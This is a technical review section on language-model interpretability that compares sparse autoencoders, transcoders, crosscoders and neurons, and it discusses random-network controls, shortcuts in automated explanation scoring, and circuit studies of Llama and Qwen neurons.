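Transcoders improve on SAEs by much less than latents improve on neurons. In the earlier test by Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B latents scored 0.14 higher than top-32 neurons on fuzzing and 0.15 higher on detection. Skip transcoders beat SAEs by 0.04 on both measures in Gemma 2 2B, a little over a quarter as much. In Llama, the MLP-output dictionary beat neurons by 0.24 on fuzzing and 0.26 on detection, while the transcoder gain was about 0.08 on each, or a third as much. These ratios are rough because they compare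 models of different sizes and averages with medians.

In Pythia 160M, however, the gain reached 0.15 on fuzzing, as large as the gap between latents and neurons in Gemma. The gain was smallest in the largest model, but four models from three families are not enough to show that it shrinks with size. If larger models also show any gain, comparisons of neurons with MLP-output SAEs have somewhat understated how well a dictionary can score.

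### Why transcoders might score higher

A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, while the encoder of an SAE trained on the MLP's output takes that output. The two also differ in what they learn. A latent's activations depend only on its encoder, so transcoders could score higher simply because patterns in the MLP's input are easier to describe than patterns in its output.

Dunefsky and colleagues removed this difference by training their SAE on the MLP block's input. They inspected 50 latents of each kind at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. With samples this small, the true difference could be anything from a lead of 10 percentage points for the SAE to a lead of 22 for the transcoder, so the result is compatible with EleutherAI's. They also saw only the examples that activated each latent most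 strongly, whereas EleutherAI tested the whole activation range.

The latents differed more clearly in what they responded to. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Such latents are easy to explain but reveal little beyond which word is present, so an SAE and a transcoder can have the same number of interpretable latents but differ in how informative those latents are. An automated comparison that included SAEs on both the input and the output would show how much of the transcoders' lead comes from their objective.

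Explanation scores also can't show whether a latent corresponds to anything the model computes. To test whether latents do, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer network on children's stories. In each MLP block, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons can fire on a token, so the block's output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, which a dictionary should recover.

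They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and k = 8. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar output direction in each dictionary. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's similarity was also higher with other values of k and other dictionary designs.

This test favours the transcoder because the sparse block has the same form, and training could have found a perfect copy of it. An ordinary MLP block has no such exact match. Even with this advantage, the transcoder recovered the vectors only approximately.

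GPT-4o-mini's explanations of 100 random neurons from the model had an average accuracy of 0.866 at telling active from inactive texts, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons and 0.605 for a narrower one that predicted text equally well. The model's neurons were sparse from the start, so a unit doesn't have to come from a dictionary to be easy to explain. Part of the latents' advantage over ordinary neurons may come from sparsity, although this is a very small model trained on simple text.

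### Transcoders against neurons

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how latents combine to produce a model's answers, compared transcoders with neurons. The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared these with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, and with neurons whose activations they set to zero below a threshold, testing many thresholds.

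Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on two interpretability measures based on a language model's judgements, and both did substantially better than neurons. The paper shows the scores only as charts, so they can't be compared with EleutherAI's figures.

Raising the activation threshold made neurons easier to interpret but discarded more of what the MLP blocks compute. At a threshold high enough to keep only strong activations, neurons scored about as well as latents from the smallest dictionaries. Anthropic therefore found that transcoders are more interpretable than neurons for a given amount of reconstruction error, which is more useful to know than how their average scores compare. The test excluded negative activations, because a positive threshold removes them all. It also applied the same threshold to every neuron, which may suit some much better than others.

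Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found only a small gap between transcoder latents and neurons. They trained transcoders to model how an MLP block changed when a Qwen model was further trained in step-by-step reasoning. With texts from the top of the activation range, the latents had detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the model's neurons. With texts drawn evenly from all activations, the latents scored 0.69 to 0.73. The team didn't run that version for neurons, so the comparison covers only strong activations. These latents are also unusual because they describe a change in a block rather than everything it does, and at most about ten are active per token.

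Cross-layer transcoders may be easier to interpret partly because they simplify what the model does. In one of Anthropic's examples, a prompt asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen. The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen latents only in layer 1. The cross-layer version is easier to read, but the per-layer latents also showed Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version would hide this reinforcement if it happens in the real model.

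*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. If A causes B and B causes C, a latent for A can write the effects of both steps directly into later layers. This produces the correct output with fewer active latents, so the sparsity penalty favors leaving B out. The remaining latents could have accurate explanations and high scores but still misrepresent how the model computed its answer.

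### Crosscoder latents that training creates

Published crosscoder scores mostly compare crosscoders with one another. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the penalty on direction lengths given above, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of text. Both had an L0 of 100.

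Researchers had classed a latent as "chat-only" when its direction vector was much shorter in the base model than in the chat model, and took such latents to represent concepts learned in chat training. The penalised crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but Minder's team found that most of them were also present in the base model.

One cause is the penalty, which can shrink a latent's vector to zero in one model. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and should contribute a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model, with a penalty weight λ of 0.4. For each model, training minimises (target − s)² + 0.4s, where s is the learned length. The solution is the target minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The learned length is therefore 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the latent appears to be chat-only even though both models use it.

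The other cause is duplication. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has a direction in both models, or with two latents that each have a direction in only one. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't discourage duplication. BatchTopK does, because it limits how many latents can be active and a duplicated concept takes up two of them. It also puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction.

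In the penalised crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by these artefacts had much lower detection scores than those least affected. Scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder were about equal throughout, and similar to those of the least affected latents in the penalised crosscoder. A poor explanation score can therefore result from how a dictionary was trained, even if the model's own concepts are easy to describe.

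The team also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output moved towards the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two outputs over the first nine tokens they measured, while the other half closed only 6%. In the penalised crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

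None of this shows whether crosscoders are more interpretable than SAEs or neurons. For crosscoders that span layers, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a lower reconstruction loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but reconstruction loss does not measure interpretability. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's release of SAEs, skip transcoders and crosscoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. These could be compared directly, but the paper gives explanation scores only for residual-stream SAEs.

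### Attachment point and activation function

Where an SAE is attached makes only a small difference to its scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual-stream SAE scored 0.02 higher on fuzzing than the MLP-output SAE. Replacing an MLP-output SAE with a skip transcoder raised fuzzing scores by more than that in all four models EleutherAI tested. A transcoder would therefore probably match or beat a residual-stream SAE too, though this is an inference from separate experiments on different models.

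The effect of reconstruction errors depends more on location. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs missed roughly similar shares of the variance, but that residual-stream errors damaged the model's predictions more. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have passed on, while one block adds only a small part of it. A residual-stream SAE may therefore have slightly better explanations but leave out more that matters to the output.

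The activation function seems to matter even less for explanation scores. Lieberum and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, on three layers of Gemma 2 9B at all three locations. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The three designs differed little in human ratings or simulation scores.

That comparison didn't include Matryoshka dictionaries, in which smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activations by themselves. Korznikov and colleagues tested Matryoshka and BatchTopK versions in their sparse model, and transcoders recovered the known vectors better than SAEs for both versions. But they measured the similarity of directions and didn't score explanations of the latents.

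## Random networks and random dictionaries as controls

Latents can score higher than neurons without matching anything the model learned. A dictionary might only pick up patterns already in the text, such as which word is present. To test this, researchers replace part of the system with something random and score the result in the usual way. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights have scored about as well as those trained on real models. A dictionary trained on a real model has also scored nearly as well when its directions had to stay close to random ones.

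### What a random control tests

These controls have a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should similarly run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain what they are looking for and see whether they still find it.

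A correction for multiple comparisons removes the salmon result. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with, and explanation scores may be among them. An explanation can be informative about a latent, and so score above chance, even if the latent reflects nothing the model learned. For example, a latent that fires on every "the" has an accurate explanation in any network that can distinguish "the" from other words.

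Randomizing a model's weights removes everything the model learned but keeps the text, tokenization and architecture. Replacing the dictionary with a random one leaves the trained model unchanged and removes what the dictionary learned about it.

### A shuffled one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran the first control of this kind in 2023, alongside their comparison of latents with neurons. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model.

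The latents from the shuffled model had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model. The trained model's latents had already scored higher than its neurons, so a dictionary can apparently score higher than neurons on this measure even when its underlying network has learned nothing.

The team found the reason by separating out single-token latents, whose 20 strongest examples all peak on the same token. The shuffled model had more of these, including latents for "span", "file" and "nature", and they kept firing on the same token even at their weakest activations, which makes them trivial to explain. The trained model's remaining latents scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as neurons. The team couldn't find sensible interpretations for the shuffled model's remaining latents, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts like code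 or LaTeX.

The overall average can hide this. Suppose, for example, that single-token latents score 0.8 in both models, and the others score 0.5 in the trained model and 0.2 in the shuffled one. If single-token latents make up 20% of the trained model's dictionary and 70% of the shuffled model's, the averages are 0.56 and 0.62. The shuffled model has the higher average even though its latents score no higher in either group.

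The trained model did better on two other measures. Its latents got higher human ratings, partly because the rating covers the output tokens that a latent promotes. Claude could also predict those tokens fairly well from explanations of the trained model's latents, but its median accuracy for the shuffled model's latents was 0.50, or chance. Shuffled weights can preserve a link between a latent and the current word, but there is no reason to expect them to link the latent to plausible next words.

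### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to multi-layer models. (The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

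- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a negative control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every token a fresh random embedding each time it occurs

The team trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents from each dictionary. The main measure is a version of fuzzing that uses the scorer's confidence. It is the probability that the scorer is more confident about a randomly chosen correct item than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is again 0.5.

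In Pythia 6.9B, scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near chance. In small models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained models narrowed as the models got larger. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list the values, and samples of 100 can't establish that two averages are equal. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages would be uncertain by about ±0.04. A difference of that size would matter little, because the gap between latents and neurons in Gemma and Llama was at least 0.14 on fuzzing.

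The result held when the team trained some of the dictionaries on a billion tokens, or varied the number of latents and the sparsity. In Pythia 1B, even a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token had similar explanation scores, although its reconstructions were clearly worse. So the score was insensitive to both the quality of the dictionary and the training of the model.

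### What the random latents respond to

The usual reply is that simple latents dominate the averages. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a forum discussion of the first version, one commenter pointed to Anthropic's earlier control. The commenter argued that the scores are similar because dictionaries for random networks still contain single-token latents, which are the easiest to explain. In a trained model, the commenter had found a latent that tracks position in the text, and wouldn't expect a random network to have one.

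Heap and colleagues provide evidence for this reply in their own paper. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

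The difference between the trained and random networks is clearer in the individual latents of Pythia 6.9B. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy generally had worse explanations. The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. A random network doesn't seem to produce such latents, and an average over all latents hides them.

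A small random sample of latents in the paper's appendix mostly supports this. Each of the nine latents from random versions fires on a single token in its strongest examples, such as "papers", "small" or "Stark". But the explanations are often poor. The explainer described a latent that peaks on the token "lat" as nouns or adjectives found in various contexts, and one that peaks on "Stark" as people or entities with authority over something. Because the explainer missed the easy explanation in these cases, the high scores may not be entirely due to the latents being easy to explain.

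Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract a latent is. They don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from training.

### Why random weights preserve explainable structure

A random network's weights stay fixed, so the same word always gets the same embedding and goes through the same calculations. Attention mixes in some of the surrounding text, but the residual stream still carries the original embedding forward. A dictionary can therefore learn a direction for a common word even though the network has learned nothing about it. The negative control fits this account. Its words have no consistent embeddings, and its scores fall to chance even though the other weights are fully trained.

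The argument also works for structure other than single words. Suppose the input x to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz + ε, where D holds the directions, z says which are active and how strongly, and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the activations z the same. The output is therefore still a sparse combination of directions, and a dictionary trained on it could recover latents that fire on the same inputs as before. If language is sparse, in that most words and topics are absent from most passages, a random layer can preserve that sparsity.

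An MLP block has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. Heap and colleagues tested whether sparse structure survives this nonlinearity by passing artificial data through a random two-layer MLP and training autoencoders on the input and output. The output was still relatively sparse. It was also fairly sparse when the input was Gaussian noise with no sparse structure, which suggests that the random MLP created some sparsity itself. GloVe word vectors, which come from counts of how often words appear near each other, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. The experiments support the view that random networks can both preserve and amplify sparsity, and the team leaves open which effect matters more in Pythia.

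### Real networks with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the dictionary instead. They first used artificial data, for which the correct answer is known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions, and trained autoencoders with a matching 3,200 latents and L0 of 20.

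When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some directions were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in language models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common directions. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

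Good reconstruction therefore doesn't imply that a dictionary has found the right directions. The percentages may not carry over to language models, because interference is probably a bigger problem in the artificial data. That data had 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, whereas the team used 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions for Gemma 2 2B. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency version was solvable.

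For the second experiment, the team trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of restriction:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps a random output direction throughout training.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** A latent's output direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

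GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents per dictionary from up to 15 of each latent's strongest examples, then used each explanation to classify 100 texts as active or inactive, with 50 of each. With BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

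The result for the soft-frozen decoder is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the latents can't have aligned with meaningful directions. But a latent can learn a lot while staying near its random starting point, because it doesn't need to align that closely with a concept to be related to it. If its starting direction is s and the concept's direction f is perpendicular to s, the latent can move to 0.8s + 0.6f and still satisfy the restriction. Its cosine similarity with the concept is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have one of about 0.02.

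Explanation scores also depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to learn. Results with these restrictions therefore show that a high explanation score is little evidence that the output direction is meaningful, which matters if researchers want to use that direction to change a model's behaviour. They don't show that random activation patterns are easy to explain.

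The paper also reports that restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones on probing (predicting a concept from the single best latent), with an accuracy of 0.69 compared with 0.72, and on editing facts in the model, with a score of 0.73 compared with 0.72. These figures use the best restricted dictionary for each measure. The frozen decoder was best at probing but scored only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was best at editing but scored 0.66 on probing. "Match" is too strong, because the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons across both models and both measures. Still, many of the gaps are small, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

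### Why EleutherAI's random dictionary scored near chance

The untrained dictionary in EleutherAI's comparison scored only slightly above guessing, which may seem to contradict these results. The difference is in which part was random:

| Study | Network | Encoder | Decoder | Explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Shuffled | Trained | Trained | Higher median than for the trained network |
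| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | Trained | Similar to the trained network, especially in large models |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Trained | Close to random | 0.88, compared with 0.90 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Random, with trained thresholds | Trained | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random | Random | Near chance |

Scores stayed high when the encoder's directions could adapt to the activations, but were much lower otherwise. A random direction in a real model usually responds to a mixture of things, and keeping only its strongest activations doesn't isolate one pattern. EleutherAI's result therefore shows that sparsity alone doesn't make directions easy to explain. It can't show that the network acquired the encoder's patterns in training, because an encoder can also learn patterns from a random network.

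### Shortcuts in the test data

Another control keeps the network and dictionary unchanged but removes the explanation. Chen tested how well simple rules can score using only how the test items were constructed. One rule counts the marked tokens in stored fuzzing runs. It works because incorrect items tend to have more marks than correct ones. The pipeline marks only the stronger activations in correct items, but gives each incorrect item as many marks as the correct items have active tokens on average.

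A version that doesn't use the number of marks in the incorrect items, and accepts any item with fewer marks than the run's maximum, scored 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 latents. The language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma latents, the difference was too uncertain to show which scored higher. In the current version of EleutherAI's software, the incorrect items that Chen built all had a mark at the same position, and rejecting every item with a mark there gave a score of 0.978.

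A token's position in a stored text also helps predict whether a latent is active there. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the activation peaks on the ninth token in 91% of the examples where the latent is active. Predicting an activation of 1 there and 0 everywhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.73 without using the text or the explanation.

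These figures show how much a scorer could gain by exploiting the shortcuts, but they don't measure how much real scores have gained. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used one shortcut. It accepted correct items 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark, though those items may also have been harder. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to count marks, which is consistent with Llama's nearly unchanged score on the rebuilt texts.

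Simulation scores were higher on the stored texts than on longer passages cut at random positions, averaging 0.48 and 0.33 for the scorer Jev. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shorter texts raised the score by 0.084 and centring had almost no effect, which suggests that the position shortcut does not explain the gap.

So far, the shortcuts do not appear to change rankings, though the evidence is limited. When Chen removed the mark shortcuts, the gap between a large and a small Gemma dictionary barely changed. His test for whether the position shortcut reorders latents found no clear effect, but it also failed to detect a shortcut he had planted in half the latents, so it could have missed a real one. EleutherAI's comparison with neurons is partly protected from the mark shortcuts because random explanations scored at chance there. A scorer that relied on the marks should have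 done well whatever the explanation said.

### What survives of the comparison with neurons

The measured difference between trained latents and neurons holds up, since none of these controls makes neurons easier to explain and the shortcuts probably don't account for a gap as large as the one in Llama. Under the tests used so far, trained latents are still a better choice than individual neurons for someone who wants units whose activity a short description can predict.

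A dictionary can get high scores by learning which words are present. In the shuffled one-layer model, this was enough for the dictionary to score higher than the real model's neurons. The result greatly weakens the usual explanation for why dictionaries do better than neurons, which is that dictionaries recover concepts the model stores in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues' other results are better evidence that dictionaries recover something the model learned. Latents that respond to more than one token had better explanations in the trained model than in the shuffled one, and explanations predicted effects on the output much better for the trained model's latents than for its neurons. But this evidence comes from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Heap and colleagues found explainable latents with high entropy in a much larger model, but they didn't score its neurons. Korznikov and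 colleagues didn't score neurons in Gemma or Llama either.

It is therefore unknown how much of the latents' lead over neurons in larger models comes from single-token latents, because the published medians for Gemma and Llama combine them with other latents. In Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable (76%), but 16 of those 38 were single-token latents. Excluding them leaves 22 of 34 (65%). Scoring neurons and latents from trained and random versions of the same model, with single-token units counted separately, would show how much of the latents' advantage depends on what the model learned.

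## Qwen and Llama neurons studied by their effects on the model

A neuron whose activations are hard to predict from a description can still have a clear role in producing the model's answer. In 2026 several groups therefore studied neurons by their effects on the output, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. Most concluded that neurons are easier to interpret than the 2023 scores suggested. Few ran the same tests on latents, so their results are better evidence about neurons than about dictionaries.

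### Circuits of neurons and circuits of latents

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many latents a circuit for subject–verb agreement needs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference, m, as the difference between the two verbs' logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities.

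To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and checked how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference with all units fixed. For instance, if the full model prefers the right verb by 4 and has no preference with all units fixed, a circuit that preserves a preference of 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. They also applied the same formula with only the circuit's units fixed, and called the result completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

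Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output, the baseline in earlier studies. This is probably because each neuron adds a vector with thousands of non-zero entries to the output, so a circuit needs many output coordinates to carry what one neuron contributes. Consistent with this, the estimated effects of individual neurons varied more than those of output coordinates and included more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for most of the total effect.

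This correction matters less for explanation scores. OpenAI's 2023 study and Anthropic's one-layer study both scored neurons before the second matrix, so the wrong baseline can't account for their low scores.

After the baseline change, neurons still did slightly worse than latents because of the method for choosing units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients over a series of steps between two inputs. The team replaced it with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation because it freezes the nonlinear parts of the network, such as attention patterns, at their values on the current input. A unit's estimated effect is the gradient multiplied by the change in the unit's activation between the singular and plural sentences.

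With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of latents. The comparison favored latents, because their circuits could include the dictionary's reconstruction error as a unit, which nobody can interpret. Neurons were also competitive with latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where wider dictionaries didn't produce noticeably smaller circuits.

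Agreement is a simple task with templated sentences, so other text might give different results. Shabalin and Piotrowski built circuits for 30 prompts that were more varied and measured how much of the influence on the output passed through the chosen units. At the same sparsity, neurons did worse than the Gemma Scope transcoders but no worse than TopK transcoders.

### Reading the neurons in a circuit

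A circuit with few units can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with large effects. They picked 23 of these whose descriptions, taken from Transluce's database, were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

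A single neuron could have a large effect. On most of 50 questions about state capitals, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, though they didn't select neurons by their measured effect on the answer.

The team chose the 23 neurons, only 9% of the 257, because their descriptions made sense. It also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in every circuit. Most of the neurons in the circuit could therefore still be hard to interpret. The team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

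Some neurons seemed easier to interpret than their descriptions suggested. The team looked at the examples that most strongly activate one neuron in an agreement circuit and concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, but Transluce's description mentions words for qualities or categories. Another neuron fires on plural subjects in English, such as "they", but its description refers to objects or concepts in general. Someone who knew that these neurons help the model choose a verb would probably have described them better.

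### Strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find out how much of a neuron's activity needs explaining. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

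When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts the router had chosen, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If activations between those percentiles hardly matter to the model, a description that ignores them may still cover what is important.

This doesn't explain why Llama's neurons scored so poorly in EleutherAI's test. That test kept only the 32 most active neurons in a layer on each token (0.2%, compared with Goodfire's 7.8%), so many weak activations can't have caused the low scores.

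### Modes and random directions

Tigges and colleagues also asked whether a neuron's important activations have one function or several. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used the result, then grouped activations with similar traces into what they call modes. Activations on passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron interacts with the rest of the network in the same way.

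Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words share an ending, so even this combination may not be arbitrary.

A neuron with one dominant mode can still be active on a wide variety of text, because modes with little effect on the model are given little weight. The number of modes also depends on how finely the grouping separates similar traces. Liu and colleagues' count of meanings per neuron had a similar weakness.

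The team included random directions as baselines, because a method that found only a few modes in any direction would show nothing special about neurons. A random direction is a weighted sum of many neurons, so its activation should have many unrelated causes. If neurons are natural units of the model's computation, random directions should be harder to sort into a few modes and harder to describe.

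Doing better than random directions would support using neurons but wouldn't show that neurons are better than latents, which also scored far above random directions in EleutherAI's test.

### What the 95% accuracy measures

AI agents wrote the descriptions of Qwen neurons after running experiments on them, which is far more effort than most studies had put into a neuron. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

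- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Substituting these for the real activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- A model wrote new text from the description. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

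The detection test is probably the least demanding, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron. For the Colorado neuron, a broad description like "places in the American West" would fit the active passages and almost none of the random ones, so it could score nearly as well as a precise description. Passages about Utah, like the difficult cases in Anthropic's 2023 comparison, would be a better test.

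An accuracy of 95% also allows many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fires in one passage in 100 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, about five of every six passages it marks as active are false alarms.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the description has to predict activations well enough to restore the model's behaviour. The test is similar to OpenAI's 2023 ablation score, but it covers only strong activations and measures recovery as a share of the maximum possible. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was recoverable, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.058.

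If text written from a description activates the neuron, the description identifies at least one thing the neuron responds to. A neuron with several unrelated meanings could also pass, because the text needs to use only one of them. The test does rule out descriptions that only fit accidental patterns in the original examples.

These figures aren't comparable with the median of 0.83 for Llama's latents on EleutherAI's detection test, because the explanations in that test came from a single prompt and the active texts came from the latents' whole activation range. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which builds on the Goodfire work, summarises the Qwen descriptions more narrowly, saying that they predict and simulate strong activations.

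### What counts as one job

In his essay, Cammarata, who also worked on the Goodfire paper, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

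He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Under the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts simply because they don't interfere with each other.

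Part of Cammarata's case comes from image models. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated concepts. This is direct evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix concepts, but language models may behave differently.

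The 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how weak the included activations are and with what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. He removed the number from a draft but restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough estimate. Among strong activations in the neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though those samples were small.

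One of his examples is a neuron for the Titanic. It activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some weak activations that seemed unrelated turned out to occur where the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had not shown because it used only the preceding text. So a poor tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. But an auditor who is free to look for connections in meaning, spelling or the next word could also find one between things that a network had combined arbitrarily. To estimate how often this happens, one would need to give the same auditor artificial units that each mix two neurons, without revealing which units were artificial.

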